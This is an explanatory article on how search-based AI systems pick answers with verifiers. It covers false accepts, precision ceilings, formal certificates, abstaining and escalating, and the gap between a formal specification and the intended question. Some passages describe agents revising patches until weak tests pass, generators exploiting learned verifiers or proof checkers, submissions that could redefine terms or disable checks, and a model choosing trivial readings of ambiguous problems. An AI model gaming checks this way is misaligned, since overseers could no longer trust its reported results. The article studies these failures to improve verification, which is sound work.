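# When an AI system that searches for answers should stop and call a human, and why search cannot certify its own result

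## What is a search-based AI system, and what does its verifier do?

A search-based AI system produces many possible answers to a task and returns one of them. It may give a language model the same prompt many times, explore a tree of partial solutions, mutate and recombine earlier attempts, or run several AI agents in parallel. Search is now a standard way to improve a model's results without retraining it. A model that is right one time in ten will very likely produce at least one right answer in fifty independent tries.

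A verifier then has to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. If no check can do this reliably, the system may return a wrong answer no matter how long it searches, and it may be better to give no answer and call a human.

### The parts, on one example

A coding agent searching for a bug fix is one example of a search-based AI system. Its task consists of the bug report and the project's code. The generator is the language model that writes patches, which are small changes to the code. Running it fifty times with some randomness produces fifty patches, called candidates. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. In this example it is the project's test suite, a set of short programs that run the patched code and compare its output with the output the developers expect. A selection rule uses the verifier's results to choose one candidate, for instance by picking at random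 among the patches that pass every test. A stopping rule ends the search, perhaps after fifty patches or once one passes every test.

Working systems follow this plan but add more steps. CodeMonkeys, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released in 2025, wrote ten candidate edits for each bug report, each with its own test script. It kept the three edits that passed the most of these model-written tests, wrote further tests to distinguish between them, and submitted one. The lab ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the issues, but the submitted edit was correct for only 57.4%. For about one issue in eight, the system wrote a correct edit but submitted an incorrect one.

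The 69.8% is the search's coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, whether or not the system selects it. (Writers on selective prediction use "coverage" for the share of tasks on which a system gives any answer, which is more clearly called the "answer rate".) If each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then N candidates give a coverage of 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p across tasks can greatly overestimate coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama 3 model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but the actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

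Iyengar writes the chance of a correct result as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it does. More sampling raises the first probability but does not, on its own, raise the second. The theoretical paper *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the two as separate resources because recognising a good candidate takes information that generating it does not supply.

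### False accepts and false rejects

Suppose that ten of the fifty patches really fix the bug and that the tests sort them like this (the counts are invented):

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | 8 | 2 (false rejects) | 10 |
| Patch is wrong | 12 (false accepts) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

A false accept is a wrong candidate that the verifier passes, and a false reject is a correct one that it rejects. A random pick from all fifty patches would be right 20% of the time, while a random pick from the twenty that pass the tests would be right 40% of the time. The tests double the chance of submitting a correct patch, but the submitted patch is still more likely to be wrong than right. Testing another fifty patches with the same error rates would not change the 40%, a limit called the precision ceiling.

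Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "correct" only for a patch that meets the actual requirement.

Verifiers' measured error rates vary widely. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges, language models that assess another model's answers, on 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but across 17 models, the tests tended to accept a larger share of the wrong programs when the generator was more capable. A false-accept rate therefore applies only to a specific pairing of generator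 and verifier, and it has to be measured again for a new model.

False rejects get less attention. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran known-correct solutions to 122 programming-contest problems through the tests supplied with them. For 35 of the problems, at least one correct solution failed. Some of these problems allowed several right outputs, but the tests accepted only one. A false reject does more harm when there are fewer other candidates. Iyengar found that when a coding agent made a single attempt per issue, filtering its patches through an AI verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, since a rejected correct patch had no replacement.

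### Verifiers that accept and rankers that only order

Some systems submit their best candidate without checking whether it is good enough. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent writes sixteen patches for each issue, a verifier gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the system submits the patch with the highest score. Because the verifier is used only to rank the patches, the system submits one even if all sixteen are wrong. Ranking first therefore doesn't show that a patch is correct.

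A verifier that accepts or rejects can turn down all of them. That leaves the system with something to report other than an answer.

A ranker becomes a verifier if it is given a threshold, such as "submit the top patch only if it scores above 0.5". Someone has to choose that threshold, which determines the rates of false accepts and false rejects. Ranking can still choose well, but whether it picks better than another method has to be tested. In Iyengar's comparison on the mathematics problems, the candidate with the highest combined score from many weak checkers was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for a choice among candidates that AI judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top scorer was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% that a single judge call achieved. A pure ranker has no way to reject every candidate, so *Verification and Self-Improvement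 in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a ranking signal a different role from a sound final verifier.

### What makes a verifier trustworthy

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three requirements for a verifier. It must be sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth. Running it must take far less computation than generating a candidate. It must also be robust under optimisation, so that a generator trained to win acceptances cannot systematically win them for false claims.

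The test suite for one bug in Django, a widely used Python web framework, is unsound because it accepts incorrect patches. The task was to change how Django gives a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The correct patch converts the password to text first, but the project's test tried only a password that was already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-ABS* that 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

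Yu and colleagues then wrote stronger tests for all of SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 of the 500 tasks at first had new tests tied to quirks of the reference patch, which the SWE-ABS team revised or removed before the main count. One in five is best read as a good estimate of how many of the accepted patches were wrong, since the new tests may still have rejected some correct ones.

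Many otherwise excellent checks are too slow or expensive to use. A clinical trial is about as sound a test of a new drug as anyone has, but it takes years, while a model can propose thousands of molecules in a day. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, describes how checking limits the speed of discovery when it takes far more resources than generating candidates. The problem is milder in software. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger test suites caught some bad patches but could also reduce the number of correct fixes, because running the tests used time that the repair system needed to generate candidates.

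Robustness is the least intuitive of the three, because a verifier can seem accurate on ordinary candidates and still fail on the ones a search finds. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this on a small task, which was to recover a hidden four-step program built from six arithmetic operations such as "double" and "square". A candidate's true score was the share of eight input–output pairs that it reproduced. One verifier ran the candidate. The other was a statistical model trained on 1,000 scored programs, and it used only surface features, namely the program's length and which operations and adjacent pairs of operations it contained.

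With one candidate to choose from, both verifiers' choices had a true score of 0.08. Choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised the score to 0.83. The learned verifier's choices improved until about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 0.10, even as the scores it assigned to them kept rising. The search had found programs that looked correct but didn't behave correctly.

This collapse does not always happen. In a larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs, results with the weak learned verifier levelled off instead of falling, and results with a stronger one kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. Both verifiers still achieved a shrinking share of the improvement that running the programs would have given. The problem can also arise without a deceptive generator. In another experiment, with real language models, Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 ordinary programs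 per problem and looked for the one that a weak AI judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored that program 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

Repetition alone has a similar effect. If a verifier wrongly accepts a given bad candidate with probability 1/4, the probability of at least one false accept in three independent chances is 37/64, or about 58% (*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*).

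Coding agents that revise their patches against tests put the same pressure on those tests. Wu and colleagues report a study in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, passed a set of AI-written tests, but 50 of them failed the withheld evaluation. After the agent revised its patches against the AI-written tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them failed the withheld evaluation. Revision therefore increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14.

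### Four ways a run can end

If the agent with its fifty patches submits one, it has returned an answer, whether or not the patch is correct. If the request was for code to break into someone's server, the model may refuse on policy grounds, which doesn't show whether the search would have succeeded. If all fifty patches fail the tests and the system reports that none was good enough to return, it abstains, and the report is a no-selection outcome. The system escalates if it also passes the bug report, the failed patches and the test logs to a named maintainer who can decide what to do. A system can abstain without escalating, which leaves no one responsible for the bug.

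The next step differs in each case, so software that calls such a system needs a way to distinguish them. Policy refusals are sometimes clearly labelled. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the company's safety classifiers stop a response, the result is marked "refusal" and given a policy category such as "cyber". It still counts as a successful response, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. The page advises retrying on a different model, since the same one will usually refuse again. That makes sense if the classifier was overcautious, but retrying after an abstention only runs more search with the same verifier.

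When a model declines in its own words, the reason is harder to identify. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer, such as the phone number of an invented person, with closely matched requests that it should decline for safety or privacy, such as the phone number of a real person. The replies look much alike, and the accompanying changes inside the model also overlap heavily. That paper calls both kinds "refusal", while *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls both "abstention" and also uses the term for ambiguous questions. A reported "refusal rate" or "abstention rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reasons for declining it counts.

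### Which tasks have a trustworthy verifier

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by what determines the right answer. For formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified code, the problem statement alone determines it. For medical diagnosis, factual questions and code with an ambiguous specification, there is a right answer, but the request lacks some of the information needed to find it, which more tests or a clarifying question could supply. For creative writing and open-ended advice, correctness depends partly on taste or circumstance, and no further information would settle it.

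This sorting is useful, but a question with a fixed answer can still be hard to check. A patient either has the disease or does not, for example, but confirming it may take surgery. Reddy M and Karmakar are stricter, saying that verifiers with all three properties exist today only where formal rules govern the domain, as in proof checking, games and program execution.

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tried, so whether it does what the user wanted can be checked only as well as the tests allow. Programming contests come close to the ideal, because their problem statements are exact and their organisers design the tests to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 programs that had passed its own tests to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Only four failed, which is under 2%, compared with roughly one in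 five for the patches to real projects in SWE-ABS. But contest tests still have gaps. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) shows two programs that a benchmark had marked correct on a problem asking for the highest possible score. Given the same seven numbers, one printed 159 and the other 167, so at least one was wrong.

Most everyday software work is further from the ideal, and adding a human reviewer does not automatically fix that. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each. The five did not all agree on 71 of the patches.

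## When does a search result come with a certificate of correctness?

When a coding agent generates fifty patches and submits one, its run shows that the generator wrote that patch and that the selection rule ranked it above the other forty-nine. Neither fact is about the bug itself, so concluding that the bug is fixed requires a four-step argument.

1. A search that returns an answer shows that a candidate turned up and that the system preferred it.
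2. The preference is relative to the verifier. With another verifier, the same fifty patches might have led to a different choice.
3. The preference shows that the candidate meets the specification only if the verifier is sound for the candidates this search produces.
4. Meeting the specification answers the user's question only if the specification states what the user meant.

The list does not include the length of the search, the number of agents or the cost. The answer may still be right, through luck or because the generator is good. The argument is only that the run itself does not show that the answer is right.

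If nine in ten of an agent's earlier patches were correct, the next one deserves some confidence. But that confidence comes from the track record, which somebody built by checking the earlier patches in some other way, and it lasts only while the tasks, the generator and the verifier stay much the same. The track record is also only evidence about the agent's answers on average, whereas a certificate is evidence about this particular answer that even someone who completely distrusts the agent can use.

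Step 2 is easy to underrate because a verifier's approval looks the same however reliable it is. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that works on mathematics in ordinary prose. One part writes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises, and the loop runs until the checking part approves or the attempts run out. All three parts use the same Gemini model. On 30 Olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which human graders scored at 98.3%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and a little over 82% of those were right. On open research problems, under a third of the approved solutions that graders could judge were correct. A weaker base model produced that last batch, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the whole drop, but the reliability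 of an approval still varied widely between settings.

### What certificates look like

Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that a certificate takes much less work to check than the answer took to find. A certifying algorithm is a program that delivers this evidence of correctness with every answer. A small separate program, the checker, reads the evidence, so nobody has to trust the large program that did the searching.

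A puzzle with three yes-or-no variables might have the conditions "x or y", "not x, or z", and "not y, or not z". The answer "x yes, y no, z yes" is its own certificate, called a satisfying assignment, because anyone can check that it meets every condition. A computer can check a million conditions in the same way. The check works equally well whether the solver searched for a week or guessed.

"No solution" is harder to certify because there is no answer to show. A solver that tried many assignments and found no solution may have missed one. Many solvers for this kind of puzzle can therefore write a proof log, a list of new conditions that each follow from earlier ones by a simple rule, ending in a contradiction. Suppose the conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two force x to be yes, whatever y is, and the last two force x to be no. The log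 consists of these two contradictory conclusions. An industrial problem can produce an enormous log, but the checker still checks it one line at a time. If a bug made the solver wrongly report "no solution", the log would contain a line that doesn't follow from earlier ones.

Proving that a solution is the best possible takes evidence that it works and evidence that nothing better exists. Suppose a workshop has 8 hours of carpentry and 7 hours of painting available. A stool takes 2 hours of carpentry and 1 of painting, and a table takes 1 and 2. A search finds a plan for three stools and two tables, five pieces in all. Checking the plan shows that five is possible, but it doesn't rule out six. For that we need an upper bound. Each piece takes 3 hours of work and the workshop has 15, so no plan can yield more than five. If the search had found only a four-piece plan, the same bound would have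 shown that it was at most one piece short of the best.

AI searches for better designs or faster programs often return a solution without a proven bound on how good any solution could be. For example, two contest programs printed 159 and 167 for the same input. If 167 is a legal score, then 159 was not the maximum, but there is no proof that 167 is the maximum either.

The most general certificate is a machine-checked proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel's acceptance establishes that this exact formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries. Acceptance does not establish that the statement captures the intended problem,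 or that the result is new or matters to anyone.

The checker itself could have a bug. Cook replies that a wrong result would then need a wrong proof that happened to hit an unknown fault in a heavily examined kernel, and that proving the wrong thing is far more likely. This argument is convincing for honest mistakes but weaker for a generator that is rewarded when the checker accepts its proofs, because a long enough search for that reward might find the fault. People who run proof checkers against AI systems now plan for this.

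A strong check can also fall short of a certificate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses an earlier benchmark of open problems, HorizonMath, which accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a high-precision numerical reference. HorizonMath's documentation says accepted formulas are "best regarded as conjectures until proven". A match to many digits is excellent evidence, but a wrong formula can also match to that many digits.

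### Does an exhaustive search certify itself?

A search that has tried every candidate in a finite space leaves almost no doubt about its result. Take a task like the hidden-program one described earlier, with four steps, six possible operations and eight input–output pairs to match. There are only 6⁴ = 1,296 candidates, and a computer can run them all in an instant. If none fits, no four-step program built from those operations does.

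The conclusion doesn't cover five-step programs. It also depends on the eight pairs: even if a program had fitted all of them, it could have failed on a ninth. Finally, it depends on the search code, because a loop that skips the sixth operation prints "none found" just as a correct loop does. A proof log would let a checker detect the missing cases, but it can't widen the search space or correct the specification.

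Few AI searches come close to trying every possible answer. A Django bug has unlimited possible patches, so after fifty have failed, the fifty-first could still work.

Solvers that combine logic with arithmetic can reply "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". They reply "unknown" when they have found neither a solution nor a proof that none exists, because time ran out or the problem lies outside what their methods can decide. For general logical formulas, better engineering can't remove the need for this reply. Jiang and colleagues recall that the classic resolution method, run fairly, eventually finds a proof of any valid formula but may run forever on one that isn't valid. If it has run for a week without finding a proof, the user can't tell whether the formula is invalid or the proof needs more time. The solver can then truthfully report only "unknown", since "no" would falsely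 claim that the search had settled the question.

Adamczewski and Bloom's results show how misleading a "no" from a failed search could be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns the trees a dense network must contain. Two failed and one produced a checked proof. Anyone who had concluded from a failed attempt that the conjecture was false or beyond the model would have been wrong.

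### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and the proof shows that it can.

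OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. It also moved agents from other Millennium problems and used its Codex coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that one of OpenAI's researchers put the computing bill at several million dollars.

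The reason to believe the theorem is the Lean version, which took another 17 hours and which anyone can run. It doesn't depend on the agents' 2.7 million messages, so it would hold even if they were all nonsense. The proof doesn't have to be pleasant to read either. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked with AI models on the closely related Euler equations, called the first proof a collaborator sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean still accepted a proof of that result.

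Quanta Magazine notes that people must still check that the Lean statement is logically equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. Small differences matter. OpenAI's solution applies a smooth outside force to a fluid initially at rest, which official alternative C permits. A breakdown with no outside force is a different theorem and needs its own proof. For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, OpenAI's agents proved the unforced version and Buckmaster and his collaborator proved the forced one; both proofs are correct, but neither can replace the other.

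For Navier–Stokes, the comparison can start from an exact description of the problem. The Clay Institute published it, with lettered alternatives, and experts have been reading it for a quarter of a century. Most questions that people ask AI systems have no comparable description.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved questions, many of them a sentence or two long. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. For a week in December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open, and mathematicians graded its answers.

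| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions the graders could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct for the question as intended | 13 |

The other 12 returned solutions were too ambiguous to grade, some because the question itself was open-ended.

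These figures measure two steps of the argument separately. The verifier wrongly passed 137 of the 200 graded solutions (68.5%), which is a failure of soundness. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13, or 6.5% of the 200, were correct and addressed the intended question.

Demanding a Lean proof would have stopped the 137 answers with broken arguments, since Lean's kernel rejects those. It would not have stopped the 50 that relied on an unintended reading of the question, because somebody could have formalised each answer with that reading and Lean would have accepted it. This is the specification gap, the difference between the statement that a verifier checks and the question that the user had in mind.

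Feng and colleagues observe that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it was unintended. Search makes this worse, regardless of what happens inside the model. If one interpretation is trivial and another has gone unsolved for fifty years, nearly all the candidates that pass an accurate check will be answers to the trivial one.

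An answer to Erdős Problem #728 can be correct but worthless. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If b equals n, both expressions equal a!·n!, so the first divides the second for every a. The gap is then a, which can be arbitrarily large. Mathematicians exclude such cases by requiring a and b to stay a fixed fraction below n, but the problem as posted didn't make the intended conditions clear.

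*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how AI solved the problem. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto posted a Lean proof produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. The proof settled one reading of the question. People on the website's forum discussed which reading Erdős had probably meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked the model whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on, and a day later there was a Lean proof of that too. The kernel accepted both proofs, but people had to discuss what the question meant to establish that only the second proof resolved it.

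Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run in which a formal proof-search agent took on Problem #741, part of which concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a word mathematicians use in several senses. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version with lower density remained open. If asked only whether the statement is true, a system could have answered "yes" or "no" with a valid certificate, depending on which sense of "density" it used.

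Proof checkers do not test for novelty, and only four of the 13 solutions that addressed the intended question were new as far as the team could tell. Two of these were full solutions and two were partial. For five of the others, Aletheia had found an answer already in print. For the remaining four, the team later found an earlier solution that the agent seemed to have reached independently.

The 6.5% comes from a year-old sweep in which non-specialists did the first round of grading quickly. Current systems have solved far harder problems, so the figure should not be read as AI's success rate in mathematics today. But the 50 valid answers to unintended questions came from loose statements, and a stronger prover could produce more such answers from the same statements.

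The gap also appears outside mathematics. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program. The formally verified software came with a guarantee for objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. Cook says that nobody would need collision avoidance if aircraft flew that way.

### Fixing the statement before the search starts

One remedy is to settle the formal statement before the search begins and not let the search change it. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, does this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each is written as a Lean statement, and an AI system must prove either the statement or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a solvable task, and disproving it requires a certificate just as proving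 a true one does.

The system under test works in one sealed container, and a program called Comparator checks its submission in another. Comparator is designed for submitters who may cheat. It requires the submitted theorem and every definition its statement uses to be identical to the trusted copy, because a submission could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so a submission cannot assume the result. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, in case the submission had switched that check off. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, users must still trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox.

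They must also trust the statements. Contributors to a public library had already formalised 50 of the conjectures, and Bloom picked the version that best represented each problem. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed every one. Where Erdős had left several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem. So the strictest verification in the field rightly begins with the judgement of a mathematician who knows the material, and a kernel can't check that judgement.

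In the benchmark run, with one attempt and up to $300 per conjecture, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to 5, at a cost of more than $220,000. Newer models may well do better. The remaining 63 conjectures are unresolved, and nobody had to grade plausible but wrong proofs to find that out.

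Requiring a formal proof can cause false rejects, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument rests on standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability for this reason. Many research questions are also difficult or impossible to state formally.

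AI can help review the statements. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns research papers into Lean. Before any proving starts, one agent checks the target theorem as people wrote it, the restated version in the project file and the Lean code for differences in hypotheses, definitions and conclusions. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything. The team formalised seven target theorems from two papers this way. The check targets common faults, such as an extra hypothesis that weakens a theorem or a missing part of a multi-part claim, and doing it early avoids a great deal of wasted proving. But like any AI judge, the reviewer has a false-accept rate, so its approval doesn't certify that the statement is right. A published target file doesn't certify this either. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended such files as a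 fixed goal for open problems but warned that the target could itself be misformalised.

### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that even a system with a perfect verifier and a perfect specification could not answer everything. Under their strict definitions, no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. A group of people trusts it if they assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving any task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

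The proof builds a program designed to contradict the system. Let A be an AI system that reads a program and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". For simplicity, assume that A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same input.

1. Write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "always stops", G goes into an endless loop. If A answers anything else, G stops at once.
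2. Suppose A answers "always stops". G then loops for ever, so the answer is false. An accurate A can't give it.
3. Suppose A answers "does not always stop". G then stops at once, so this answer is false too. A must say "don't know".
4. Since A says "don't know", G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and has a short proof that G always stops.

The person has solved a task on which A must abstain. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In that proof, the program examines a recorded run of A instead of calling A directly.

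Much of this dates to the 1930s, when Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it stops. An accurate system that always finishes therefore has to abstain on some programs. Panigrahy and Sharan add a person who can solve a case on which the system abstains. That person's advantage comes from a single premise, that A is accurate. Without it, the person knows only that G stops if A is accurate, which A could also work out. But A can't announce that G stops, because announcing it would make it false.

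So the theorem gives people no special insight, since another AI system that trusted A could also correctly declare that G stops. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made the much stronger argument that results of this kind show no machine can match the human mind. Their argument is heavily contested, partly because people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan say their own claim is different and narrower.

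Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the new system has its own version of G. Allowing a modest amount of error doesn't help either. Even if the system can answer with probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always abstains.

Another version, which bears directly on search, uses a time limit T. The program loops forever unless A declares that it won't stop within T steps, in which case the program stops immediately. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps. If A said so early, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong, so A has to stay silent until the limit has almost passed. The question is decidable, because A could watch the program for T steps. But however large T is, A can't safely use the person's short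 proof to announce the answer early.

The theorem shows very little about ordinary tasks. It guarantees that at least one unanswerable case exists for each system, and the case it builds is a program that consults that same system and does the opposite. Neither a Django bug nor the 488 Erdős problems for which Aletheia returned no solution are like that. The Erdős problems are questions about numbers, graphs and points in the plane, so the theorem explains none of those abstentions. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern worst cases. They suggest, more speculatively, that self-referential calls may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. A coding agent asked to verify software that calls the agent would be a step in that direction. For now, the theorem's practical use is to rule out any claim that a system can answer every question about programs and never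 be wrong.

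## Does searching longer make the selected answer more likely to be correct?

Searching longer makes the selected answer more likely to be correct, but only up to a limit that depends on the generator and the verifier. The limit is close to 100% with a proof checker, which accepts almost no wrong candidates. It can be far lower with a test suite or an AI judge, and on hard tasks a long search with either of these mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer.

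### The success formula

Suppose a system generates N candidates for one task and returns one at random from those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the true-accept rate (the share of correct candidates accepted) and f the false-accept rate (the share of wrong candidates accepted).

1. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp.
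2. A candidate is wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate, right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
3. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system returns an answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many other candidates there are.

Multiplying the last two results gives the probability that the system returns a correct answer:

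success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to searches that mix several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the product approaches the first factor, the precision ceiling, which doesn't contain N.

Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones. Then a = 0.09 and s = 0.135, so the ceiling is 67%.

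| Candidates | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 30 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | almost 0% |

In every row, two-thirds of the answers that the system returns are correct. Searching longer makes the system more likely to return an answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct. The system might as well stop at the first candidate that passes, which takes 1/s candidates on average, or about seven here. When Iyengar simulated this on programming-contest problems, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget and succeeded about as often.

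If only one candidate in a hundred is correct, the selected answer has at most about a 15% chance of being correct with the same verifier. A search of a hundred tries then returns a wrong answer 84% of the time. If no candidate can be correct, even a much stricter verifier will eventually accept a wrong one. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong candidates (f = 0.01) has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of rejecting 300 in a row, so the system returns a wrong answer about 95% of the time.

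The ceiling is easier to calculate as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × t/f. In the first example, the generator's odds are 1 to 9, and the verifier multiplies them by 18, which gives 2 to 1. With p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, a 99% ceiling requires a verifier that accepts at most about one in 11,000 wrong candidates.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same ceiling using a different branch of mathematics. In their version, the improvement over a single unchecked candidate is proportional to t − f. A verifier that accepts right and wrong candidates equally often therefore gives no improvement, even if it accepts very few of either.

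### How far selection falls behind generation

A search can find correct answers far more often than it selects them. In Iyengar's analysis, the small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer for 61% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, after ten tries at each. With up to 10,000 tries, that rose to 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting, which selects the most common final answer, stayed near 43%. More samples make it clearer which answer is the most common, but that doesn't help if the most common answer is wrong.

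Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of verifier errors. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math questions, and Hou randomly reversed a chosen share of an accurate grader's verdicts.

| Verdicts reversed | Selected answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 21% |

A random answer was correct 21% of the time, so a grader with half its verdicts reversed was no better than picking at random. The 53% is below the 70% ceiling that the formula gives for p = 0.21, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. But p is an average here, and for 23% of the questions none of the 32 answers was correct. A verifier that passes one wrong answer in ten will pass at least one of 32 wrong answers 97% of the time, so nearly all of those questions got a wrong answer.

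The same faulty grader did much less damage when Hou used it to train the model. Reversing 10% of the verdicts removed little or none of the improvement. Training averages over many verdicts, whereas a single wrong verdict can cause a wrong answer to be selected.

### Why answers found late are less reliable

Iyengar's work builds on *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that false accepts limit the accuracy of repeated sampling at any budget. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two similar sets of programming exercises, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine whether a program was really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

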